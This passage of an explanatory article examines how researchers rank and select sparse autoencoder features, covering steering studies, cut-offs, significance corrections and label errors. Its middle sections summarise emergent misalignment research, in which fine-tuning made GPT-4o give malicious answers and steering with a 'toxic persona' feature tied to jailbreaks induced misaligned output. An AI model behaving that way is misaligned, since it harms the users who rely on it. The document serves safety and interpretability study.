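Suppose a feature has 0.4% of the activation inside the windows and 0.1% of the activation outside. If it responds equally to all ten words, its score is 0.004 − 0.001 = 0.003. If it responds equally to five of them, *H* is 0.70, and with α = 0.7 the score is 0.0021. If it responds only to "wait", the score is −0.001.

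Galichin and colleagues computed the score on 10 million tokens for an SAE with 65,536 features and kept those above the 0.997 quantile, which left 200. The score depends on several choices that they made by hand:

| Choice | Value | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Ten | Word frequencies, earlier linguistic research and the authors' own reading |
| Window | Two tokens before, three after | Common practice in keyphrase extraction |
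| Penalty exponent α | 0.7 | "A reasonable default" |
| Quantile | 0.997 | About 200 features is feasible to read |

The researchers acknowledge that the window and the penalty need further testing and that the list may miss some kinds of reasoning. A different list would probably have produced a different shortlist. In addition, no score can rank the part of the model's activity that the SAE's dictionary leaves out. The SAE's reconstructions explain 68.5% of the variance in the model's activity according to the 2025 version of the paper, or 84.2% according to the 2026 conference version.

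### The review of 200 dashboards

The authors then read the dashboards of all 200 features. They accepted a feature if it met three criteria:

1. The relevant concept is reliably present in the text whenever the feature is active.
2. The feature activates in a variety of reasoning tasks.
3. Its effect on the model's next-token predictions is interpretable and has to do with reasoning.

Forty-six of the 200 features (23%) passed. The authors sorted the behaviour of these features into uncertainty, exploration of alternatives and reflection on earlier steps. They say the activation patterns of the other 154 were too ambiguous to classify with confidence, but they don't claim that those features are irrelevant.

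Whether 23% is a good result depends on what share of randomly chosen features reviewers would have accepted. The score helped a great deal if that share is 1%, but very little if it is 20%. Galichin and colleagues used controls elsewhere in the study, such as the random banned words, but they describe no control features in the dashboard review. The second criterion also looks easy to meet, because the examples on the dashboards came from a collection of reasoning problems and solutions.

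Other evidence in the paper is more favourable. The researchers took an SAE trained on an ordinary language model and ordinary text, then trained it further on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. None of the 46 features were present at the start, and only 4% appeared after further training on reasoning text with the ordinary model. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on which was introduced first. This suggests that many of the features depend on something the reasoning model learned, because reasoning text produced few of them with the ordinary model. It doesn't show that the features carry out reasoning, and Ma and colleagues later found that many features chosen by comparing reasoning with other text respond to a few particular words.

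### Steering the reasoning features

To see whether the accepted features affect performance, Galichin and colleagues steered the model with each one, adding it to the model's activity at twice its maximum activation. They first tested all 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. They then tested the best nine on three benchmarks, along with feature 3942, which they included because it made answers much shorter. They report results for seven of these ten. Without steering, the model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its outputs averaged about 12,400, 3,900 and 7,900 tokens respectively. The table shows how steering changed accuracy, in percentage points,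 and output length, in thousands of tokens (in brackets).

| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61104 | +13.4 (−0.4) | +1.8 (−0.3) | +3.0 (−0.4) |
| 16441 | +6.7 (+1.6) | +1.8 (+0.2) | +4.0 (+0.4) |
| 25953 | +6.7 (+0.4) | +1.0 (+0.3) | +3.0 (+0.2) |
| 4395 | +3.4 (+2.3) | +2.2 (+0.2) | +2.0 (+0.6) |
| 46691 | +3.4 (+1.6) | +1.0 (+0.3) | +4.0 (+0.1) |
| 16778 | +3.4 (+1.7) | +0.8 (+0.8) | +1.0 (+1.1) |
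| 3942 | +3.4 (−1.3) | −0.2 (−0.5) | −3.5 (−1.2) |

Steering the best of the seven features raised the score on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, but the test has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of four problems. Two other features gained two problems each, and the remaining four gained one each. All seven did better than the unsteered model, but they share a single baseline. If the unsteered model was unlucky on a problem or two, all seven gains would be overstated.

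The MATH-500 gains are hard to interpret because the features were picked using the same benchmark. GPQA Diamond is a fairer test, and six of the seven features showed gains of 1 to 4 points on it.

It is also unclear how the baseline was measured. The steering results are for the majority answer among four attempts, and the unsteered model's results have the same label. But the unsteered results are identical to those in the word-ban experiment, which are labelled as single-attempt accuracy. If the unsteered model had only one attempt per problem, voting alone could explain part of the gains.

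Galichin and colleagues conclude that amplifying some reasoning features prolongs the model's thinking and is associated with better performance. Five of the seven features fit this pattern, but feature 61104, which had the largest AIME gain, made the output shorter on all three benchmarks. The paper describes no steering with random features, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is specific to the 46 features.

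### Ranking by effect

Galichin and colleagues had people review the features first, then tested the features' effects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reversed this order in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They were studying emergent misalignment, a surprising result of fine-tuning (further training on a small, specialised dataset). After fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad advice about a subject such as car maintenance, GPT-4o also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

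The search for the features responsible had four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour. Compute how much each of 2.1 million features rose in mean activation, and keep the top 1,000.
2. Steer the original model with each of these features at one fixed strength. Have a language model grade the answers, and keep the 40 features that produce the most misalignment.
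3. Steer with each of the 40 at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, where 1 is the typical size of the activity in that layer. Use the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the ten features with the strongest effect.
4. Interpret those ten, using the texts that activate them most and the tokens they promote.

The first step is still an association score, but it compares two models on the same prompts instead of one model on two sets of texts. Steering then reorders the list. The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth by change in activation. It responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. The other nine features in the final ten ranked between 31st and 573rd by change in activation, and many relate to sarcasm. Six of the ten ranked below 200th, so Wang and colleagues would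 have missed them if they had read only the top 200 dashboards, as Galichin and colleagues did.

The first ranking also depended on the prompts. When Wang and colleagues used examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature fell to 58th place, and two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. This is a problem for anyone who has no suitable prompts because they don't yet know what misbehaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues describe their own case as relatively straightforward, since they already knew about the behaviour, a language model could grade it easily, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow.

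The features' effects alone didn't show what they represent. To interpret the toxic persona feature, the team re-examined its activations and found that it responds strongly to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It responds most strongly to jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. Its highest activation separates these prompts from harmless ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with a ROC-AUC of 0.93.

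Features that become less active can matter too. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies the same method to the features whose activation fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and reports that several of them represent a helpful assistant and promote well-behaved answers.

### How well association predicts effect

Steering with 1,000 features takes a lot of computation, but a high association score alone is not enough to identify the relevant features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and took the 200 features for each subject whose activation rose most after harmful fine-tuning. They compared these models with ones fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, so that features for medicine or law would largely cancel out. Most of the top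 features still had no obvious connection to misalignment, and many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a prompt.

The researchers then read the explanations and picked about 30 features per model whose explanations suggested jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and similar themes. Of these 126 features, 25 (20%) made a well-behaved model misaligned when used for steering. A feature's position in the activation ranking did not correlate with how well it steered.

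This study includes the kind of control that ReasonScore lacks. For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same top-200 lists. These produced misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features they had picked. Reading the explanations clearly helped, but both groups came from the top of the activation ranking, so the comparison does not test whether that ranking was better than a random draw from the whole dictionary.

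Association scores are also an imperfect guide for steering with many features at once. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four rankings, including difference in mean activation and difference in activation frequency. Using more than the first few hundred features generally improved steering little and sometimes made it worse. In another test, they kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from the next 100. Some of the 32 random draws steered better than the original top 100. A few better sets are unsurprising with that many draws, but they show that the ranking had not found the best set.

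One likely reason is that the features that detect something in the input are often not the ones that influence the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature an input score and an output score. The input score is high if the tokens that activate the feature are also the ones its direction promotes. The output score measures how much more likely those promoted tokens become when the feature is amplified. Few features scored highly on both. Features in early layers mostly had high input scores, and those in later layers mostly had high output scores. One early-layer feature activates on the word "primary", but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word.

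The output score needs only one run of the model per feature, so filtering with it takes little compute. Arad and colleagues report that, after they removed features with low output scores, steering was two to three times as good as in an earlier benchmark study. The improvement over their own unfiltered features was smaller but still useful, from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another.

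Attribution offers another way to estimate effects cheaply. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, adopted it because the OpenAI pipeline could discard an influential feature at the first step. They sample a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and estimate how much each feature contributed to each answer. At token *t*, the estimate for feature *i* is

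$$\delta_{i,t} = -(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{a}_t-\bar{\mathbf{a}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here **d**ᵢ is the feature's direction, **a**ₜ is the model's activity and **ā** is its average over many prompts. The gradient **g**ₜ is the rate at which the loss changes with the activity, and a lower loss means the model gives the answer a higher probability. If the gradient is −0.2 and the activity is 3 above average, both measured along the feature's direction, δ is 0.6. Returning the activity to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6, so the feature was making the answer more likely. The score is δ for the bad answer minus δ for the good answer, averaged over tokens and pairs. The same gradient can be used for all two million features, but the approximation is poor if the gradient changes much between **a**ₜ and **ā**.

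Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked features by attribution and by change in activation in two models. One showed emergent misalignment (35 pairs of answers), and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't (148 pairs). In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by change in activation. The same feature came first both times. It promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produced aggressive, incendiary text.

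Even a strong steering effect shows only that amplifying a feature can produce the behaviour, not that the feature produces it in ordinary use. Vetter and colleagues found that, in two of their models, turning down the feature that was best at making a well-behaved model misaligned did not reliably make the misaligned versions behave again. Those versions were presumably misaligned for some other reason. An association score has the opposite weakness, because it shows that a feature is active when the behaviour occurs but not that the feature contributes to it.

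## Setting the cut-off for review

A ranking doesn't show where reviewers should stop, so researchers set the cut-off using a fixed score, a rank, a significance test or the number of dashboards they have time to read. Their choice largely determines how much of the reviewers' work is wasted.

### Scores, ranks and reading time

The simplest rule is to review every feature that scores above a fixed cut-off. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) studies SAE features from two small Pythia language models. It links each feature to the next token most over-represented where the feature is active. A feature passes if this token is more than four times as common there as in the text overall. A fixed cut-off applies the same standard to every dictionary, but reviewers can't know in advance how many features will pass.

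Taking the top *k* features fixes the length of the list instead. In all their experiments, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's *d*. This rule returns 100 features even when the dictionary has none for the behaviour in question. A quantile cut-off works the same way but keeps a fixed share of the features, so the list grows with the dictionary. The 0.997 quantile that Galichin and colleagues used left about 200 of 65,536 features, but it would leave about 50 of 16,384 and 3,000 of a million.

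The cut-off should also reflect how much time reviewers have. At three minutes per dashboard, someone with two free working days can read about 320, and some of those should be control features. It seems sensible to let this number set the maximum length of the shortlist, and to use a minimum score only to remove candidates that are clearly not worth reviewing. When researchers combine two rules, one of them often has no effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also restricted its list to the 150 most over-represented features from each of four SAEs, and all of these passed the limit of four anyway.

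### The base-rate problem

Few features are relevant to any one behaviour, so even a good score can produce a shortlist of mostly irrelevant ones. Suppose that 66 of 65,536 features (0.1%) are relevant, and that the score puts 90% of these and 1% of the rest above the cut-off. The shortlist would then contain 59 relevant features and 655 irrelevant ones. Reviewers would have to open 714 dashboards, and only 8% would show a relevant feature.

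In general, let π be the share of right features in the dictionary, *s* the share of right features that pass the cut-off, and *f* the share of wrong ones that pass. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

When π is this small, precision depends far more on *f* than on *s*. Catching every right feature would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while halving *f* would raise it to 15%. The table compares this cut-off with two stricter ones, using invented pass rates and a review time of three minutes per dashboard.

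| Right features that pass | Wrong features that pass | Right on list | Wrong on list | Precision | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 59 | 655 | 8% | 36 hours |
| 75% | 0.2% | 50 | 131 | 27% | 9 hours |
| 60% | 0.05% | 40 | 33 | 55% | 3.6 hours |

The strictest cut-off loses about 20 right features and saves 32 hours. That would probably be acceptable to someone who wants a few features to steer with, but it might not be to someone checking a model for signs of deception.

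Even at a precision of 8%, reviewers would find one of the right features every 36 minutes, compared with every 50 hours if they opened dashboards at random.

But when a smaller share of the features on a list are right, reviewers' mistakes make up a larger share of what they accept. Suppose reviewers accept every right feature and wrongly accept 5% of the others. From the longest list, they would accept 59 right features and 33 wrong ones, so more than a third of the accepted features would be wrong. From the shortest list, they would accept 40 right features and one or two wrong ones.

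### Significance tests and corrections

If the wrong features have no relation to the labels, a significance test at *p* < 0.01 will still pass about 1% of them by chance, as in the example. Testing thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests therefore produces many false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which ran many tests without correcting for their number, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The 2025 paper deliberately repeats the mistake on a copy of the language model BERT with random parameters. Some patterns in the model's activity correlate with whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative, at *p* < 0.05, although the model has learned nothing.

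The Bonferroni correction divides the *p*-value limit by the number of tests. For 65,536 features, a limit of 0.05 becomes about 0.0000008. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. That is stricter than a review needs, since a reviewer can reject a false positive in a few minutes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false finds on the list instead. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last rank *j* at which

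$$p_{(j)} \le \frac{j\,q}{m}$$

where *m* is the number of tests and *q* is the share of false finds that the researcher will tolerate. Every feature up to that rank stays. Suppose ten features have *p*-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.041, plus five above 0.1, and *q* is 0.05. The limits for the first five ranks are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure keeps four features. An uncorrected test at 0.05 would keep five, and Bonferroni would keep one.

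The economist Carlson (2025) proposes a version that fits a review even better. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* uses about 10,000 SAE features to look for differences between groups of texts, such as survey answers. The method limits the probability of making *k* or more false finds, and Carlson suggests choosing *k* based on the resources needed to investigate them. A team that has time to check the dashboards of nine false finds could set *k* to 10 and the probability limit to 5%.

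The guarantee holds only for small *k*, so Carlson recommends a placebo test. In an experiment with a treatment group, the researcher randomly reassigns the group labels and repeats the whole analysis, so anything it finds must be false. The same test would work for any cut-off on an association score. In the base-rate example, shuffling the labels would still leave about 655 features above the cut-off, as long as the wrong features are unrelated to the labels. The team would then know that most of its 714 candidates were chance finds before reviewing any of them. Shuffling can't expose a feature that responds to poetry rather than flattery when all the flattering texts are about poems, because the feature's association with the labels is real.

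Knockoffs are another way to control the share of false finds. The researcher builds artificial copies of all the features, each with the same correlations with the other features as its original but no link to the labels, then fits a model to the originals and copies together. A feature is kept if the model gives it clearly more weight than its copy. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to 4,096 sentences labelled positive or negative and kept 129 of 512 features at a target of 10% false finds. On average, up to 13 of the 129 would be false.

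Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. This is too strong, because a feature can fail a test for lack of data. The method also needs more texts than features, so Enkhbayar first cut the dictionary from 32,768 features to the 512 most active. The third-best feature in the results was active on only 5% of the sentences, so other rare but useful features may well have been among the 32,256 that were never tested.

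With enough texts, even a tiny difference can pass a corrected test, so some researchers also set a minimum size for the association. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) searches 16,384 features for those that mark a chosen set of protein sequences. A feature must pass Benjamini–Hochberg at a false discovery rate of 0.001, have a log odds ratio above 1 and be active in at least 5% of the chosen sequences. The study then ranks the features that pass by log odds ratio and takes the top *N*.

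A statistically significant score, like other association scores, doesn't show that a feature affects the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to select 39 features for a task about the languages of different countries. In an example they picked afterwards, the model had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

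### How tuning inflates precision

Research teams rarely try only one setting. They may compare several measures, layers and ways of averaging over tokens, and then report the combination that worked best. Suppose a team tries 20 independent settings, each with a true precision of 60%, and reviewers judge 30 features from each. Measured precision will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/30), or about 9 percentage points. The best of *m* such results will on average be about

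$$p + c_m\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the true precision, *n* is the number of features reviewed per setting, and *c*ₘ is the average highest value among *m* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws, *c* is 1.87, so the best setting will look about 77% precise. The team would report 23 right features out of 30 for a setting that is no better than the other 19. Reviewing 300 features per setting would bring the figure down to 65%, but it would take 6,000 reviews.

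The inflation is smaller if the 20 settings are 20 cut-offs on one ranking. These lists are nested, so the top 40 contains all of the top 30. Because their results share most of the same reviews, they rise and fall together, and the team has far fewer independent chances to get lucky. Suppose the true precision is 60% at every depth and the shortest list has 30 features. The constant *c* is then at most about 0.80, however many cut-offs the team tries, so the best one will look at most about 67% precise on average, which is still 7 points too high.

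### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of data and measure its precision on separate data. In the example, the team would take the setting that looked best and have reviewers judge 30 features from its shortlist that nobody had seen. On average, 18 of the 30 (60%) would be right. The margin of error would be about plus or minus 18 percentage points, so it would be better to review 100 features, which reduces the margin to about 10.

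Researchers also need to split the texts, because a score can reflect chance patterns in the texts used to compute it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* used 60% of its data to train the SAEs, 20% to link features to tokens and 20% for a final test. In that test, the researchers removed each feature from the model's activity and checked whether this hurt predictions of the linked token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the selected features that they could test, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The cut-off was clearly useful, although many of the features it selected lacked this kind of support.

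In the same study, the researchers could not run the test on 191 of the 600 features they had selected, because the linked token was too rare in the held-out last fifth of the data. Anyone looking for rare behaviours should check before splitting the data that the held-out set will contain enough examples.

If a team checks the result on a held-out set, moves the cut-off and checks again, it is tuning on that set too, and the set is no longer held out. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the related problem of watching an experiment's results as they arrive. It uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that remain valid no matter how often someone checks them. They were developed for interventions on networks, but the same idea could let reviewers stop early once the precision of a fixed shortlist is clear enough.

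HypotheSAEs, a method from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, combines held-out data with a correction for many comparisons. Its purpose is to find out what in a text predicts some outcome, such as which headlines attract clicks. The SAE has only about a thousand features and works on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. The procedure goes as follows:

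1. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most of their weights to zero. Adjust the penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
2. Have a language model write an explanation of each one, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".
3. Have a language model mark which held-out texts match each explanation.
4. Test whether the marks predict the outcome in the held-out texts, with a limit of *p* < 0.0025 for each explanation.

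The limit is 0.05 divided by 20, or 0.0025. The correction has to cover only the 20 chosen features because the held-out texts had no part in choosing them. Correcting for the whole dictionary would have lowered the limit to about 0.00005. The looser limit partly makes up for the data lost to the split. Movva and colleagues used 8,800 headline pairs for training and kept 4,400 for the final test, an unusually large share, to make real effects easier to detect. With only a few hundred texts, splitting may leave too few in either part, and testing every feature at once, as Carlson does, looks more attractive.

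Movva and colleagues tried the method on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. In each case, 15 of the 20 explanations passed, for a total of 45 out of 60, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. The researchers also produced a list of 100 explanations for the Congress speeches, of which 33 passed, so five times as many candidates yielded only about twice as many finds. The pass rate is an imperfect measure of precision, because the test puts all the explanations into one regression, where a true explanation can fail if it overlaps with others. But it gives an idea of how quickly returns can fall further down a ranking.

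The final test applies to the explanation rather than the feature's activations. This is a strength here, because a feature that predicts clicks is of little use to a social scientist if its explanation doesn't predict them too.

### An audit of multiple-choice errors

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, combined most of these rules in one pipeline. They asked whether features that predict a wrong answer also cause it. They gave questions from eight multiple-choice datasets to two Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and recorded SAE features at two layers of each.

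A feature can predict errors without having anything to do with knowledge. For example, if a model often gets questions wrong when the correct answer is C, a feature that responds to the letter C will predict errors. The researchers therefore presented the questions in three templates and several answer orders, which produced nearly 1.5 million prompts. They split the original questions roughly 60/20/20 into discovery, validation and test sets before making these variants, so that variants of the same question could not end up in different sets.

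They used the variants for four artefact controls:

- **Option letter:** how much the feature's activation depends on which letter is correct, for the same question and template.
- **Prompt template:** how much it depends on the template, for the same question and answer order.
- **Answer order:** how much it varies when only the order of the answers changes.
- **Text:** how closely it follows the topic, the length of the text or similar properties.

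The program converts each result to a percentile among the features tested in the same setting, and a feature's artefact risk is the highest of the four:

$$a = \max\{q_{\text{letter}},\ q_{\text{template}},\ q_{\text{order}},\ q_{\text{text}}\}$$

A feature with percentiles of 0.35, 0.62, 0.91 and 0.40 has a risk of 0.91. The limit is 0.80, so this feature fails, although three of its four percentiles are below it. A feature that contributes in several settings must stay within the limit in all of them.

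The researchers ran the selection separately for two pools. The main pool contains features that are active on the question, the options, the model's written reasoning or the last token of the prompt. The "oracle" pool contains features that are active on the correct option or on the strongest wrong one, so building this pool requires knowing the correct answer. Each "feature" in the table is one feature in one SAE.

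| Step | Main pool | Oracle pool |
|---|---|---|
| Rank features by how well they predict errors and uncertainty | 81,304 | 48,888 |
| Apply the artefact limit and other minimum requirements | 2,205 | 1,100 |
| Take the top of the ranking | 300 | 300 |
| Keep features whose directions bear strongly on the choice of answer | 55 | 22 |

The second step removed more than 97% of the features in each pool. Besides screening out artefacts, it required each feature to be active on at least 100 prompts in one setting and on fewer than 95% in every setting, to contribute evidence from at least two datasets, and to point in a reasonably consistent direction. In the last step, the researchers compared each feature's direction with the directions that promote the right answer and the strongest wrong one. They also capped the number of features from any one SAE so that no single SAE could fill the list.

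The artefact limit is relative. As Nourbakhsh and colleagues point out, a risk of 0.80 is not an 80% probability that a feature is contaminated. If the four controls were unrelated to one another, 59% of features would fail in any single setting, however many artefacts the dictionary contained. An absolute limit, such as a maximum share of variance explained by the option letter, would be easier to interpret, but someone would have to choose the maximum.

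The researchers adapted an earlier method, HalluSAE, which selects features that predict wrong answers but doesn't screen them for artefacts. Of the 711 features it used, 679 (95.5%) were over the limit in every setting where the method selected them. That is well above 59%, so the method seems to favour features tied to format or topic, though this doesn't show that all 679 are purely artefacts. The 711 features predicted errors only slightly better than random active features, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.761.

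The pipeline ends with interventions rather than human review. On test questions only, the researchers set each of the 55 selected features to zero or to its mean, or amplified it by one of three amounts. They did the same with random active features. In about 41,000 interventions on the question or the options, changing the selected features altered the answer only 102 times. Of these changes, 35 corrected a wrong answer, 36 made a right answer wrong, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. The 35 corrections came from just 14 combinations of feature, prompt and position.

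In these positions, the selected features still corrected more of the initially wrong answers than the random ones did (0.19% compared with 0.06%). They also caused a larger average shift in the model's preference between the right answer and the strongest wrong one (0.187 compared with 0.146). But the difference in shift size was no longer clear after the researchers adjusted for how far each intervention moved the feature and for other differences between the groups. At the last token of the prompt, the random features had the larger effect. Without held-out questions and random controls, the researchers could easily have mistaken the features that passed such a strict selection for the causes of the model's errors.

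After the artefact filter, 26 of the 55 features in the main pool still had a tag for a possible artefact or for a particular topic or format. Reading all 55 dashboards would take less than three hours.

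## Label errors and unstable rankings

A ranking can be wrong before anyone chooses a cut-off. Association scores compare texts by their labels, and some of those labels will be wrong. Explanation scores are often based on a few dozen texts, so a different sample may give a different ranking.

### Random label errors

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 texts contain some concept, and that one feature is active on exactly those 100. A language model labels the texts with what most people would consider good accuracy, missing 10% of the texts that contain the concept and wrongly marking 2% of those that don't.

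The F1 score is a common way to compare a feature with labels. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here precision (*P*) is the share of the feature's active texts that carry the label, and recall (*R*) is the share of labelled texts on which the feature is active. The feature is active on exactly the 100 texts that contain the concept, but its F1 is low because of label errors. The labeller marks 90 of those texts and 198 of the other 9,900, so more than two thirds of the 288 labels are wrong. This gives a precision of 90/100 = 0.90, a recall of 90/288 = 0.31, and an F1 of 0.46.

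The same labeller does far less damage when the concept is common:

| | Concept in 1% of texts | Concept in 20% of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Texts with the concept | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correctly marked | 90 | 1,800 |
| Wrongly marked | 198 | 160 |
| Precision of the perfect feature | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall of the perfect feature | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| F1 of the perfect feature | 0.46 | 0.91 |

A fixed cut-off of 0.5 would therefore reject a perfect feature for the rare concept and might accept a mediocre one for the common concept. F1 scores can be compared across concepts of different frequency only if the labels have almost no errors.

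Within one concept, the effect on the ranking depends on the measure. Random label errors multiply every feature's difference in mean activation by the same factor, 0.31 in the rare case. ROC-AUC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so the perfect feature scores 0.66 instead of 1. The features keep their order on average, but the gaps between them are less than a third as wide, so chance differences between samples can more easily change that order.

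Label errors can change the order of features ranked by F1 even without such chance differences. For example, a narrow feature that is active on 50 of the 100 concept texts and no other texts has an F1 of 0.67 with correct labels. So does a broad feature that is active on all 100 and on 100 other texts. With the noisy labels, the narrow feature's F1 drops to 0.27 and the broad feature's to 0.38.

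The easiest fix is to have a person recheck the texts that the labeller marked. In the rare case, that means reading 288 texts instead of 10,000. If the person removes all 198 wrong marks, the perfect feature's F1 rises to 0.95. A second automatic labeller with the same error rates can also help. If a text counts only when both labellers mark it, about 81 right marks and 4 wrong ones remain, and F1 is 0.88. This assumes that the labellers' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for two language models and even more doubtful for one model asked twice.

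### Labels that follow a shortcut

Systematic errors are worse, because they can put the wrong feature first. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are flattering, but the labeller marks a reply as flattering whenever it contains the word "amazing". Sixty of the flattering replies contain the word, and so do 40 of the others. A feature that is active on exactly the 100 flattering replies gets an F1 of 0.6, while a feature that is active on exactly the replies containing "amazing" gets 1.0. Correct labels would reverse the two scores. Collecting more texts doesn't help if the same labeller marks them, and a held-out set with the same kind of labels would also rank the wrong feature first.

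Real shortcuts are usually harder to spot. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried to find features for good reasoning. They used a public collection of solutions from reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labelled solutions with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and those with at most 0.5 as bad, and kept 1,000 of each. Then they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations as it processed these solutions.

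The researchers measured separation with the silhouette, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when texts lie closer to their own group than to the other. The silhouette was 0.005 with all the features, which means no separation. It was 0.79 with only the features that distinguished the groups best, after the researchers mapped the texts onto a simple chart. A high value was to be expected, because they had picked those features for separating these same texts.

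They then looked at what the labels tracked. Good solutions had a median length of 1,211 words, compared with 453 for bad ones. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, and the reasoning part had a proper end in 100% and 83%. Simple classifiers that used only the text, and nothing from inside the model, could tell the groups apart fairly well:

| What the classifier used | AUROC |
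|---|---|
| Words and short phrases | 0.84 |
| Words and short phrases, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, end of reasoning and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

On held-out solutions, the classifier based on words and phrases scored 0.75.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the labels largely track whether a solution is complete, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20 either way. Removing the answer formatting barely lowered the word-based classifier's score, so the two groups must also differ in other ways. The checks do show that a program that only counts words can separate "good" from "bad" reasoning in this collection, so a feature that separates them may have nothing to do with reasoning.

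The two features the researchers interpreted are consistent with this worry. One responds to mathematical symbols, and the other to words such as "formula" and "remember", along with some common function words. Long, finished solutions plausibly contain more of both. The researchers also tried an SAE that others had trained on ordinary text, but none of its features separated the groups well enough to meet their threshold. They took this to suggest that their own SAE had fitted the particular texts they gave it.

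A fairer comparison could rank features using the roughly 690 bad solutions that contain a boxed answer and good solutions of similar length. More generally, researchers with two labelled sets of text can train a word-count classifier on them in minutes, before computing any feature scores. If the classifier does well, its most heavily weighted words are shortcuts to look for.

### Paying people to label

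People can correct some of a language model's mistakes, but they make mistakes of their own and cost more. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Beyond Top Activations*, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw an explanation of a neuron in an image recognition network and marked the images that matched it. The explanation's score was the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activation across the whole collection of images, not only those that activated it most.

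Having workers label every image is too expensive. Labelling 50,000 images for one explanation costs about $600, and a few thousand neurons would cost around a million. The workers also disagreed with the known labels about 23% of the time. The first version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), warns that for rare concepts even a small error rate produces more false positives than true positives. If 100 of 10,000 images show a concept and one worker judges each image, a 23% error rate gives about 77 true positives and 2,277 false positives. A majority vote among three workers gives about 87 true positives and 1,330 false positives.

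To reduce the cost, Oikarinen and colleagues chose the images more carefully. In a random sample of 180 images, a concept that appears in one image in a thousand will be missing altogether about 84% of the time. They therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The probability of drawing image *x* is

$$q(x) = 0.8\,q_{\text{guide}}(x) + 0.2\,p(x), \qquad q_{\text{guide}}(x) \propto |\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)|$$

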